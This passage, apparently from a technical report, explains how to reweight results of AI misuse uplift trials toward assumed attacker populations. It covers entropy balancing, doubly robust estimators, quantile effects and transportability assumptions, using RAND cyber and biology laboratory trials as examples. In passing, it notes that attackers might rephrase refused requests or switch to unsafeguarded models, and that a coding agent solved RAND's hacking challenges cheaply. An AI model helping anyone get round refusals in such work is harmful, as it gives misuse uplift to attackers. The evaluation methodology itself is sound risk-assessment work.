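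weight proportional to exp(λ·x) = exp(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the participant's characteristics. A computer searches for the values of λ at which the weighted averages match. A positive λ gives more weight to people with more of that characteristic, and a λ of zero leaves it alone.

With only one yes-or-no characteristic, the search is easy to do by hand. If x is 1 for novices and 0 for technical people in the evenly split trial, novices have a weighted share of exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + 1), which equals 0.8 when exp(λ) = 4. The weights are again 4 to 1, and the estimate is again 15.4 points.

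Researchers who evaluate medicines call this method matching-adjusted indirect comparison. They use it when they have individual records from one study but only published averages from another. According to *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025), the method matches the averages directly, which modeling participation does not, and generally produces more stable weights.

Matching the average of a trait doesn't match the rest of its distribution. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of beginners, intermediates and experts, with skill scores of 0, 1 and 2, while the attackers are half beginners and half experts. Average skill is 1 in both groups, so entropy balancing on that average leaves all the weights equal, even though no attacker is an intermediate. If uplift falls in a straight line with skill, from 30 points to 20 to 10, the weighted trial still gives the right answer, because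 average uplift is 20 points in both groups. But if uplift is 10 points for beginners, 40 for intermediates and 10 for experts, the weighted trial gives 20 points when the attackers' true average is 10. These numbers are invented, but the second pattern is plausible for a task where beginners can't follow the AI's advice and experts don't need it.

According to Sheng and colleagues, with enough data, the method gives the right average outcome if either the outcome or the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) is a linear function of the matched characteristics. For uplift, it is enough that the uplift is linear, because randomization makes the rest of the outcome cancel between the arms. An analyst who doubts that either condition holds can match more features, such as the share of people at each skill level instead of the average score, but this requires assuming more about the attackers. Sheng and colleagues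 also developed a method that allows weights with other shapes, though the number of matched averages still limits how complicated the shape can be.

Matching the share of attackers with each characteristic can still leave the share with a combination of them wrong. Suppose 20% of attackers have training and 20% have plenty of money, and that the two are unrelated among the volunteers. If the analyst matches only these two shares, training and money remain unrelated in the weighted sample, so 4% of it has both. Among real attackers, the people with training might also be the ones with money, so the true share could be as high as 20%. If AI access mainly helped people with both, the estimated benefit could be too low by a factor of five. The analyst can fix this by assuming a value for the share with both and matching that too.

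Chance differences between the arms matter here, as with cells. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* (2022) adds constraints so that the weighted arms match both the target and each other. According to the paper, this makes the estimates more precise and keeps them accurate in more situations.

### Predicting the outcomes instead

Another approach uses no weights. The analyst fits a model to each arm that predicts a participant's outcome from their characteristics. Call the prediction with AI m₁(x) and the prediction without it m₀(x). The outcome-model estimator applies both models to the attackers and averages the difference:

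estimated uplift among attackers = sum over x of q(x) × [m₁(x) − m₀(x)]

If each model uses the success rate in each cell, this method is the same as post-stratification. A regression helps when there are too many cells for that. It can treat years of experience as a number and use everyone's results to estimate how success changes with experience, including at experience levels that only a few participants have.

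The estimate then depends on the model having the right form. In the invented trial of 400, suppose the analyst fits a model in which skill affects success but everyone gains the same number of percentage points from AI. The model estimates this gain at 11.5 points, so the estimate is 11.5 for every attacker population, whether 10% or 90% of the attackers are novices. Dahabreh and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a separate model in each arm if there is enough data, which lets every covariate modify the effect. A regression will also produce a prediction for attackers unlike anyone in the trial, without any sign that it is extrapolating. With weighting, the analyst can at least see the gap, because a cell with no participants has nobody to weight.

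### Combining weights and predictions

The doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions and uses the weights to correct them. For the AI arm it is

estimated success rate with AI = [sum over x of q(x) × m₁(x)] + [weighted average of Y − m₁(x) over participants in the AI arm]

where Y is a participant's actual outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure). The control arm has the same formula with m₀, and the estimated uplift is the difference between the two rates.

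The second bracket estimates how far the predictions are off, on average, among people like the attackers. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero for every kind of person, so the correction is about zero even when the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the correction estimates the model's average error among attackers and removes it. The estimator is therefore accurate in large samples as long as one of the two models is right. The invented trial shows both cases, along with what happens when neither is right:

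| Outcome model | Weights | Predicted uplift | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in each cell | All equal (wrong) | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Ignores skill (wrong) | 1.6 and 0.4 | 11.5 | +3.9 | 15.4 |
| Ignores skill (wrong) | All equal (wrong) | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 |

In the middle row, the outcome model predicts 46.5% success for everyone with AI and 35% for everyone without it. The weighted success rates are 35.4% and 20%, so the predictions are 11.1 points too high in the AI arm and 15 points too high in the control arm. Correcting both adds 3.9 points to the uplift.

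Dahabreh and colleagues compared the estimators on simulated data in which every model was correct. In one setting, 200 of 2,000 people were in the trial, and the true average effect among the rest was about 0.9 on the simulation's scale. The unadjusted trial average was 0.77 too high. All the adjusted estimates were close to the truth on average, but some varied much more than others across simulated trials. The standard deviation was 0.28 for the outcome model, 0.39 to 0.51 for three versions of the doubly robust estimator, and 1.06 for inverse odds weights that add up to a fixed total. Weighting alone removed the bias, but it varied so much that its typical error (the root mean square) exceeded that of the unadjusted average.

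This favors the outcome model only because the simulation gave it the right shape. In a real trial nobody knows the right shape, and the doubly robust estimator gives up a little precision for some protection against choosing the wrong one. But Dahabreh and colleagues caution that when the outcome model is wrong and the weights are highly variable, the doubly robust estimator can do worse than that model alone.

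Analysts can also compute all the estimates and compare them. Dahabreh and colleagues did this for a trial of heart surgery in which 731 patients had agreed to randomization and 955 eligible patients had declined. In the trial, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points. For the patients who declined, the methods gave estimated reductions of 1.3 to 1.9 points. The researchers took this agreement as a sign that the result didn't depend heavily on the choice of model, although all the confidence intervals included zero.

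### When the target is assumed

Most of these methods come from medicine, where researchers usually have records of real patients in the target population. An analyst of attackers has only an attacker model. The formulas still work, but with several changes.

The weights are easier to compute here than in medicine, where the analyst has to estimate q(x) from a sample. Here the analyst takes q(x) from the attacker model and p(x) from the trial's records. With a small number of cells, the analyst can divide q(x) by p(x) without modeling participation. The weights are then right for that attacker model by construction, so the double protection matters less and the main reason to add an outcome model is precision. With continuous covariates, or with only a few assumed averages, the weights can still be wrong.

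None of the estimators protects against a wrong attacker model, because both the weights and the average of the predictions depend on q(x). In the running example, if 30% of attackers are novices and the analyst assumes 80%, the true average is 8.9 points, but post-stratification, weighting, outcome modeling and the doubly robust estimator all give 15.4. Agreement between methods, which was reassuring in the heart surgery study, is therefore not evidence that the attacker model is right.

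A confidence interval also means something different when the target population is assumed. Sheng and colleagues derive a formula for entropy balancing in which the uncertainty has one part from the trial and another from the target sample. The second part shrinks as the target sample grows, and it is zero for an assumed population. The interval then covers only chance variation in the trial. It means that if attackers had the assumed mix of characteristics, and if the method's other assumptions held, their average uplift would probably lie in this range. To see how much the result depends on that mix, analysts have to try other attacker models.

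Standard software often expects a sample from the target population, which the analyst can supply by simulating people from the attacker model, as in the example with 1,000 attackers. But simulating a million people instead of a thousand adds no knowledge about attackers. To measure uncertainty, the analyst should resample the trial participants and keep the attacker model fixed.

*Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) points out that someone who has only the averages of a target sample can draw conclusions about the people in that sample, but not about the wider population they came from. An attacker model avoids this problem because its assumed averages define the target, but that target may not resemble any real group. Medical researchers can sometimes check a transported result against outcomes that doctors recorded in the target population, but nobody has comparable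 records of how attackers perform with and without AI.

### What uplift researchers do now

Uplift researchers mostly deal with the difference between volunteers and attackers through recruitment and caveats. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that samples represent the most relevant users. It warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know more about the subject. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative sample "probably impossible" and advises researchers to record each participant's demographics as fully as ethics rules allow. An analyst would need such records to compute weights, and the records would have to include the characteristics that modify uplift.

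Paskov and colleagues list reweighting among the ways to repair a trial after the fact, to account for imbalance (chance differences between the arms) or attrition (participants dropping out). These weights restore the comparison between the arms for the people recruited. They also list analysis after the trial as a partial answer to the problem of recruiting the right population, but Paskov and colleagues don't describe how to weight a sample toward attackers.

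*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes, among its 33 guidelines, defining the target population, distinguishing it from the sample, and reporting how well the two compare. According to the paper, applying a result to a new context requires either replication or a transport analysis. It gives no procedure for a transport analysis, and none of its examples uses an assumed population of attackers.

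The published analyses largely describe the participants themselves. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares human studies from 2023 to 2026. It lists statistical methods ranging from pass and fail counts to mixed-effects models, which allow for differences between participants and between questions. Its own trial of 527 teams uses tests that compare the ranks of scores.

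Without weights, readers have to work out for themselves how volunteers' results apply to attackers, or the researchers do it in their conclusions. Reflection concluded from its small trial of two models that neither materially helps "novice threat actors", though it acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was a large outlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cautions that the results of misuse studies depend on who takes part and what resources they have, so the choice of attacker profile matters a great deal.

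Risk modelers rely on expert judgment. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, human experts and language models acting as experts both estimated how much AI would raise the total risk from one kind of ransomware attack. The humans' estimates were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The closest example to an uplift trial reweighted for attackers comes from software engineering. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) simulates an experiment in which programmers work with or without AI, then carries the result over to a population of 1,000 with a different mix of experience. In the simulation, AI helps programmers less the more experienced they are. The paper compares two transport methods with a plain difference in means and with a regression that lets the effect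 vary with experience. An analyst of an uplift trial would need the same calculation, but with attackers as the target population.

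## How can the whole spread of outcomes be carried over, not only the average?

The methods so far estimate the attackers' average result with AI and without it. When the outcome is a score or a completion time, the average can hide what matters most for risk, which is whether anyone does well enough for an attack to succeed. Many participants may be so far short of that threshold that a small change in their score makes no difference. If AI access lifts one person past the threshold and slightly lowers the scores of four others, the average may not change.

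Economists have faced the same problem. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) cites welfare reform experiments that changed the distribution of family income in ways the average missed. In *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*, Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed a large health insurance trial in Oregon and found that coverage increased the number of doctor visits, especially at the upper end of the distribution.

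### Comparing ranks and thresholds

Let F₁(y) be the share of a population that would score y or less with AI, and F₀(y) the share that would do so without it. These are the two cumulative distributions. The quantile Q₁(τ) is the lowest score at which F₁ reaches τ, so Q₁(0.9) is the 90th percentile with AI. The quantile treatment effect is the difference between the two quantiles at the same rank:

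QTE(τ) = Q₁(τ) − Q₀(τ)

An analyst can also fix a score c and compare how many people reach it:

change in the share who reach c = (share scoring c or more with AI) − (share scoring c or more without AI)

On a graph with scores along the bottom, the quantile treatment effect is the horizontal distance between the two cumulative curves, and the change at a threshold is the vertical distance. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) notes that the average effect equals the average of the quantile treatment effects over all ranks. Gains at some ranks can therefore cancel losses at others in the average effect.

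### An example with ten participants per arm

In this invented example, a trial scores progress from 0 to 10 and counts 8 or more as success. Each arm has five novices and five technical participants.

| | Scores without AI | Scores with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 |
| Technical participants | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

Novices average 3 points in both arms, and technical participants average 7 in both. The average uplift is zero in each group, so reweighting it by skill would give zero for any mix of attackers.

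To carry over the whole distribution to attackers who are 80% novices, the analyst starts with the same weights as before, 1.6 for each novice and 0.4 for each technical participant. The weights in each arm add up to 10, so each novice represents 16% of attackers and each technical participant represents 4%.

The analyst then goes up the scale in each arm, adding the shares of everyone at or below each score. This gives the two weighted cumulative distributions:

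| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below, without AI (%) | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 84 | 88 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| At or below, with AI (%) | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 80 | 100 |

The last step is to compare the score distributions with and without AI. The cumulative share first reaches 90% at a score of 7 without AI and 9 with it, so the quantile treatment effect at the 90th percentile is +2 points. At the median, the score falls from 4 to 3, an effect of −1. The share of attackers above the success threshold of 7 rises from 8% without AI to 24% with it, an increase of 16 percentage points.

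Without weights, the 90th percentile would rise by only one point, from 8 to 9, and the success rate by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%. The weights matter because the person AI helped is a novice, and novices are more common among the attackers than in the trial.

*Causal Inference for Quantile Treatment Effects* (Sun, Moodie and Nešlehová, 2021) gives a general formula of this kind, in which the analyst chooses a weight function that defines the target population. *Efficient Transported Distributional and Quantile Treatment Effects with Surrogate-Assisted Missing Primary Outcomes* (Wang, 2026) derives a doubly robust version for a target population with known covariates but no outcome data, as with attackers. This work is recent, and most established theory on transporting trial results still concerns averages.

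### Who gained two points?

When AI raises the 90th percentile by two points, the person who would be at that percentile without AI may gain nothing. In the example, that person is a technical participant with a score of 7. Technical participants have the same scores in both arms, so the simplest explanation is that this person would also score 7 with AI. The percentile rose because novices overtook people like them.

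The two-point change would be that person's own gain only if everyone would have the same rank with AI access as without it, an assumption economists call rank invariance. Under this assumption, the quantile differences have the same distribution as the individual effects, according to *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022). If ranks do change, the quantile differences tend to understate the size of the individual effects, because moves up and down the ranking partly offset each other.

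A trial can't directly check whether people keep the same rank with AI as without it, because each person is in only one arm, but the results by skill group can sometimes rule rank preservation out. In the example, 20% of attackers score 9 with AI. If ranks were preserved, these would be the top 20% without AI, and at least four fifths of them would be technical people. In the AI arm, however, four fifths of those who score 9 are novices, so if the scores are taken at face value, AI access must have changed the order.

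A weaker assumption, rank similarity, lets people move up or down the ranking by chance but not systematically. *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* (2020) notes that even this assumption can fail, for example in retirement saving. Some employers match what their workers pay into a plan, so joining may move those workers up the ranking of savers more than it moves others. In an uplift trial, people who are good at questioning a chatbot could move up in the same way.

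An analyst needs an assumption about ranks to say which people AI helps, but not to estimate how many more attackers would succeed. Even the claim that AI took the best novice from 5 to 9 assumes that novices rank in the same order with and without AI, because the novice who scored 9 with AI might have scored 1 without it.

### Quantile effects in cells don't average

The effect within a skill group is a separate quantity again. Among novices, the 90th percentile rises from 5 to 9, a gain of 4 points. (With five people in a group, the 90th percentile is the top score.) Among technical participants it stays at 9. Post-stratification would suggest averaging these by the attackers' shares:

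0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 points

But the change at the attackers' 90th percentile is 2 points. The average gives the wrong answer because a person's rank within a group differs from their rank in the whole population. Without AI, the attackers' 90th percentile is a score of 7, which is above every novice's score but only at the 60th percentile among technical people. So the changes at each group's 90th percentile don't determine the change at the 90th percentile overall. Sun and colleagues show that the effects do agree in the special case where the treatment moves everyone's outcome by the same amount.

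The remedy is to combine the groups' distributions before finding the quantiles. For studies with several groups and periods, *Quantile and Distribution Treatment Effects on the Treated with Possibly Non-Continuous Outcomes* (2024) likewise derives the overall effect from weighted distributions, not from a weighted average of quantile effects.

Changes at a threshold do average. The share of novices who reach 8 rises from 0% to 20%, and the share of technical participants stays at 40%, so

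0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 percentage points

which matches the earlier result. Reaching a threshold is a yes-or-no outcome, and the share who reach it is an average. All the methods for averages therefore apply to it unchanged. For most questions about attackers this makes the threshold the more convenient choice, as long as the researchers set it before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick whichever score shows the largest gap.

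### A stronger assumption

Carrying over a whole distribution requires a stronger assumption than carrying over an average. Degtiar and Rose explain that exchangeability of the average effect is enough for the average. For quantiles and thresholds, the analyst usually assumes that volunteers and attackers with the same covariates have the same distribution of scores, with and without AI.

Suppose the best novice attackers have worse equipment than the best novice volunteers, so they score 3 instead of 5 without AI and 7 instead of 9 with it. They still gain 4 points and the average uplift is still zero, but none of them reaches 8, so the 16-point increase disappears.

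In a second paper, *Nested Sensitivity Envelopes for Transported Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026), Wang derives bounds for cases where this assumption is only roughly true. The analyst sets a limit on how much more or less common each score could be among attackers than among volunteers with the same covariates. If the limit in the example is a factor of two, between 10% and 40% of novice attackers would succeed with AI, compared with 20% of novices in the trial. For technical attackers, the range is 20% to 70% in each arm. The change in the overall success rate could then be from −2 to +42 percentage points. That range does not include sampling error, which would be very large with ten people per arm.

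### Which outcomes suit quantiles?

If participants can only pass or fail, quantiles add no information beyond the difference in success rates. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of participants succeeded with AI and 6.6% without it. The quantile treatment effect is therefore zero except between the 93.4th and 94.8th percentiles, where the control arm has a pass and the AI arm has a fail. That range is 1.4 points wide, the same as the difference in success rates.

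Recording how far participants progressed gives more information than recording only whether they succeeded. Hong and colleagues divided four of their five tasks into numbered steps, from never starting to full success, and set an intermediate milestone for each task. In the last task, 18.2% of the AI arm reached the milestone, compared with 9.2% of the control arm. This gap was 9 points, while the gap in full success was 3.8 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. An analyst could weight both comparisons to an attacker model, or weight the whole distribution of steps.

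However, the steps are not equally far apart. Going from step 3 to step 4 may take an hour, while going from step 4 to step 5 may take a month, so a gain of "one step" at some percentile has no fixed meaning. An average score has the same problem. The share of people who reach a particular step doesn't depend on how far apart the steps are.

This approach depends on accurate records. In the same trial, the original coding counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the correct materials for one task. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that many of them had requested a range of materials that merely included the right ones. Only 29 had made choices in their final attempt that could have worked. A threshold at this step would have put 73% of the AI arm above it under the original coding, but 38% under the revised one. To compare the arms, researchers would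 have to recode the control arm by the same rule.

Quantiles suit time to completion because some participants never finish. Averaging requires either assuming when they would have finished or counting everyone's time only up to the end of the trial. A quantile only requires that enough people finish to reach the chosen rank. In the cell culture task of Hong and colleagues' trial, the median time to success was 45.2 days without AI and 31.1 days with it, a difference of 14 days. The average time, counted only up to the end of the trial, differed by only 6 days. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so neither figure measures working speed alone.

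The three later tasks have no median completion time, because fewer than half of the participants in each arm succeeded. But in one of them about one in six people succeeded, so an analyst could still compare the arms at the 10th percentile, the time by which the fastest tenth had finished. Zhang and colleagues recorded each participant's final score and submission time on one of their test sets, which would allow comparisons by score or by time.

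### The tails of small samples

The ranks of most interest are often the hardest to estimate. If a trial arm has ten people drawn at random from a population, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) that none of them belongs to the population's top tenth. The best score in the arm would then fall below the true 90th percentile.

Weighting can make the estimate depend on a single person. In the example, the whole effect comes from the novice who scored 9 with AI and represents 16% of attackers. If that novice had scored 3, the changes at the 90th percentile and at the success threshold would both be zero.

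When scores are in whole points, their quantiles jump from one value to the next, and Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the usual confidence intervals for quantile effects are not valid as a result. They instead compute a confidence band around each cumulative distribution, find the range of quantiles that fits inside each band, and subtract one range from the other. The result is valid for scores and counts, though it can be wider than necessary.

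Statisticians have methods for ranks too extreme to appear in the data. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the larger observations to estimate how fast the tail thins out, then extrapolates. It applies this method to the effect of a college education on very high wages. The method assumes a continuous outcome with a long tail of a particular shape. A progress score that stops at 10 has no such tail, so an uplift trial provides little information about the best attacker in a thousand unless it recruits many more people near the top of the scale.

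## What must be true for the reweighted result to hold for attackers?

Reweighting adjusts a trial's results to match the attackers' mix of skills, but it can't make volunteers act like attackers or make the trial's AI and tasks match those of a real attack. The result therefore applies to attackers only under several assumptions, and the trial's data can't confirm the most important ones.

In the table, Y(1) and Y(0) are again a person's outcomes with and without AI access, and x is a cell. A is 1 for people who have AI access and 0 for those who don't, S is 1 for people in the trial and 0 for attackers, and E stands for an average.

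| Assumption | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If A = a, then Y = Y(a), for S = 1 and S = 0 | AI access and success mean the same in the trial and in an attack, and being in a trial doesn't itself change how people do |
| Exchangeability of the arms | E[Y(a) given x, S = 1, A = a] = E[Y(a) given x, S = 1] | Within each cell of the trial, people with and without AI are comparable |
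| Positivity of assignment | Pr(A = a given x, S = 1) > 0 | Everyone in the trial could have landed in either arm |
| Exchangeability of volunteers and attackers | E[Y(1) − Y(0) given x, S = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) given x, S = 0] | Volunteers and attackers in the same cell have the same average uplift |
| Positivity of participation | Pr(S = 1 given x) > 0 for every x found among attackers | Every kind of attacker had some chance of being in the trial |
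| Common measurement | x has the same definition for S = 1 and S = 0 | A "novice" in the attacker model would also have counted as a novice in the trial |

The first five rows follow the tutorial by Dahabreh and colleagues, except that the fourth row requires only that the average difference in outcome between arms be the same for volunteers and the target population. The tutorial's main version requires the average outcome in each arm to be the same. That stronger assumption lets us estimate the attackers' success rates as well as their uplift.

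Dahabreh and colleagues expect the first three assumptions to hold in a randomized trial of a well-defined treatment. They call the fourth strong and untestable, because testing it would require outcomes from the target population. The fifth fails for people the trial's rules excluded, such as biologists with years of laboratory experience, so reweighting can't represent them. An exclusion doesn't matter if it is based on something that doesn't affect uplift. For example, Hong and colleagues recruited only around Boston, but where people live probably doesn't change what a chatbot can teach them.

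For attackers, consistency is also in doubt, because "AI access" is much less well defined than a dose of a drug.

### Is the comparison inside the trial sound?

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but people in the control arm may later find a way to use AI. If AI helps them, the measured uplift will be too small. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network. In exit surveys, four of the 76 control participants still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The problem could be worse in longer or less supervised trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who expects more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug.

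Participants may also share what they learn. One person's result then depends on whether someone else had AI, so Y(1) and Y(0) no longer have a single value for each person. The laboratory trial kept the two arms in separate spaces and had everyone work alone. That protects the comparison, but the trial's result therefore describes people who work alone.

Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have AI, so the measured effect includes any effect of participants' expectations about it. Attackers would also know whether they have AI, so the effect of expectations is part of the real effect. But the trial assigns AI at random, while attackers choose to use it, perhaps because they already expect it to work, so their expectations may affect them differently.

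### Is it the same AI and the same task?

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their trial doesn't estimate what a person could do with the safeguarded versions. Half of the AI users in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues encountered refusals, but the effect of a refusal depends on the user. A paid volunteer might give up after the second attempt, whereas a determined attacker might keep rephrasing the request or switch to a model without safeguards.

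The AI can also change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, and the trial ended on August 22. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that nominally the same model had started refusing more requests after an update. A trial that spans such changes estimates the effect of the whole sequence of systems.

An attacker who can pay for more computing power may get more help from the same model than a volunteer did, so the treatment can differ even when the model doesn't. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on simulated attacks and reports that performance kept rising with the logarithm of the computing power spent on each attempt.

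The trial's tasks and conditions must also match those attackers would face. To simulate a novice without outside help, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, allowed participants to read online forums but not to post, and prohibited them from studying the subject outside the four-hour sessions. They also provided an equipped laboratory and left obtaining materials out of the task. They caution that the results don't show whether participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. RAND's cyber challenges had no active defenders. A reweighted result from either trial would still describe only these tasks under these conditions.

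A transported estimate can be far off if the AI system changes. In RAND's June 2026 follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues solved all of the trial's challenges with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only a little, to deal with stalled processes.

A reweighted estimate is an average of the uplifts in the trial's cells, so it can't fall outside their range. On the easiest attack chain, every mix of novices and technical participants gives an uplift between 5 and 18 points. On the harder chains, where nearly everyone failed in both arms, every mix gives roughly zero. But for a person who can run an agent that solves the harder chains, uplift on those chains is close to 100 points, which no attacker model could have predicted from the trial.

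The follow-up didn't test novices, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installing the agent daunting. The ability to install and run software may now matter more than hacking skill. If so, new estimates for the old cells wouldn't be enough, because the cells would divide people by the wrong characteristic.

### Would an attacker with the same skills gain as much?

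Even if the AI, the task and the measured skills all match, attackers may differ from volunteers in motive, persistence, secrecy, help from others and available time. These differences bias the estimate only if they change uplift within a cell, and they could raise or lower it.

Attackers may have more time than the laboratory trial's eight weeks, which could make uplift smaller or larger. In the trial's cell culture task, the median time to success was about two weeks shorter with AI. If AI mainly makes people faster, the control arm would keep catching up after eight weeks, and uplift would be smaller for attackers who can spend a year. On a task that hardly anyone finishes in eight weeks, extra time might instead let the people with AI finish, which would make uplift larger.

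Attackers' motivation could make their uplift smaller or larger than that of trial volunteers. Aguirre and colleagues found that uplift among novices was strongest on the first questions of each attack chain. They think AI gave participants some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Someone already set on an attack doesn't need the motivation, so they might gain less from AI than a volunteer. But they might also put more effort into getting good answers from the AI, and gain more.

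Secrecy could also either raise or lower uplift. A person who can't risk asking a colleague or a supplier for advice may rely on AI more, which would increase uplift. But they may also avoid commercial AI services for fear that the company will read their conversations. Help from others raises success without AI, so a group with an expert member may gain less from AI. But a group can also give the AI work to whoever is best at it, which could increase uplift.

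With so many effects in opposite directions, an analyst can't assume that the volunteers' result is a lower or an upper bound for attackers.

### Drawing the differences

A selection diagram helps an analyst work out which of these characteristics to adjust for. It is a graph of causes and effects with an extra node for the difference between two populations. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed the method, and *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) describes how to use it.

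The analyst first draws a graph that is valid for both volunteers and attackers, with arrows from causes to effects. The analyst then adds the selection node S and every cause of success that is distributed differently in the two populations, and connects S to success by every path that timing or expert knowledge can't rule out. Leaving out an arrow amounts to a strong claim that the two populations don't differ in that respect.

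A simple diagram for the laboratory trial might have these paths:

- S → laboratory experience → success
- S → motive → persistence → success
- S → secrecy → help from others → success
- AI access → success

The analyst deletes any arrows that point into AI access, because the trial assigned it at random. The result can be transported if the measured covariates block every remaining path from S to success. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a chain blocks that chain, so adjusting for laboratory experience blocks the first path. If the trial recorded nothing else, the second and third paths stay open. The diagram also shows where one measurement can replace another. For example, the analyst doesn't need to know people's motives if there is a good measure of persistence and motive affects success only through persistence.

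The researchers have to measure persistence as a trait before the trial, for instance with a long, tedious test. They can't use the number of hours a participant worked during the trial, because access to AI may have changed it. Selection diagrams can in principle handle variables that the treatment affects, but Huitfeldt and colleagues knew of no published example that made a convincing case for doing so.

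The diagram includes every cause of success that differs between the populations, even one that raises success equally in both arms, which is more than an estimate of uplift strictly needs. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) show in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that to transport a difference in percentage points, it is enough to adjust for the characteristics that modify this difference and are distributed differently in the target population. But the arrows don't show which causes modify the uplift, so the analyst has to justify each omission separately.

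### Do the covariates mean the same thing?

Weights also go wrong if the trial and the attacker model use the same word for different people. RAND sorted its participants into skill tiers, while an attacker model might count someone as a novice because they made careless mistakes and got caught. Suppose the model says that 80% of attackers are novices, but half of those would have landed in RAND's technical tier. The true novice share is then 40%, and the average uplift is 10.2 points instead of 15.4. (The shares here are invented, as are all those below unless a source is named.)

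Familiarity with AI is especially hard to match because it changes quickly. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using AI models before the trial. Attackers may have had no training, or they may have used AI daily for years.

Data on attackers can also come from the wrong part of the population. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts of malicious actors who used AI in cyber operations. Accounts like these are among the best evidence of who misuses AI, but they leave out attackers who don't use it. *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizability and transportability analyses* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2022) examines the same problem in medicine, where researchers often define the target population as the patients who took a particular drug. The estimate then doesn't describe everyone who might take it.

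Suppose there are 800 novice attackers and 200 technical ones, and that 25% of the novices and 75% of the technical attackers use AI. An AI company would see 200 novices and 150 technical attackers in its logs. Weighting the RAND estimates to this mix gives 12.4 points, compared with 15.4 for all attackers. The 12.4-point estimate could be wrong even for attackers who use AI. If the novices who choose AI learn faster than other novices, the trial's 18-point estimate for novices may not apply to them, because the trial assigned AI at random. Chiu and Dahabreh show that when such unmeasured differences affect both who uses a treatment and how well they do, the standard methods may not estimate the effect in any meaningful population.

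### What can a subgroup test show?

Researchers can at least check whether uplift varies with the characteristics a trial records. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of AI access varied with prior biology experience, prior experience with AI models, nonverbal reasoning or how often people searched YouTube. They tested this only for the cell culture task, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

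The results are compatible with large differences in AI's effect between people with different levels of biology experience. For each standard deviation of experience, the effect of AI on the odds of success was multiplied by an estimated 0.68 (the ratio of odds ratios), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.36, where 1 would mean no change. In cell culture, AI access multiplied the odds of success by about 1.79. If that is the effect for a person with average experience, the interval implies that AI could multiply the odds by anywhere from 0.61 to 2.43 for someone one standard deviation above average. If that person had a 55% chance of success without AI, as in the control arm, AI could lower it by as much as 12 percentage points or raise it by as much as 20.

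The overall uplift in cell culture, 13.6 points, has a standard error of about 7.8 points. If the researchers split the sample into two equal halves by experience, the standard error of the difference between the two uplifts would be twice as large, about 15.5 points. The difference would have to be about 30 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 13 points, like the one between RAND's estimates for novices and technical participants, a trial of this size would detect it only about 13% of the time. The trial would need four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall uplift.

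The trial admitted only novices, so it can't show how uplift differs for people with two years of laboratory experience. It also can't show whether uplift depends on characteristics that nobody measured, such as willingness to break the law. A larger trial of the same kind of people would have the same limits.

The tests also compared odds ratios, not percentage-point gains. Nonverbal reasoning strongly predicted success in cell culture, so even if the odds ratio were the same for everyone, the percentage-point gain would depend on reasoning ability.

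### Which measure of the effect stays constant?

The choice of scale matters most when attackers and volunteers in the same cell have different chances of success without AI. Suppose AI access raises volunteers' success rate in one cell from 5% to 10%, while attackers in that cell would succeed 20% of the time without AI because they are more persistent. The attackers' success rate with AI then depends on which measure of AI's effect the analyst holds constant.

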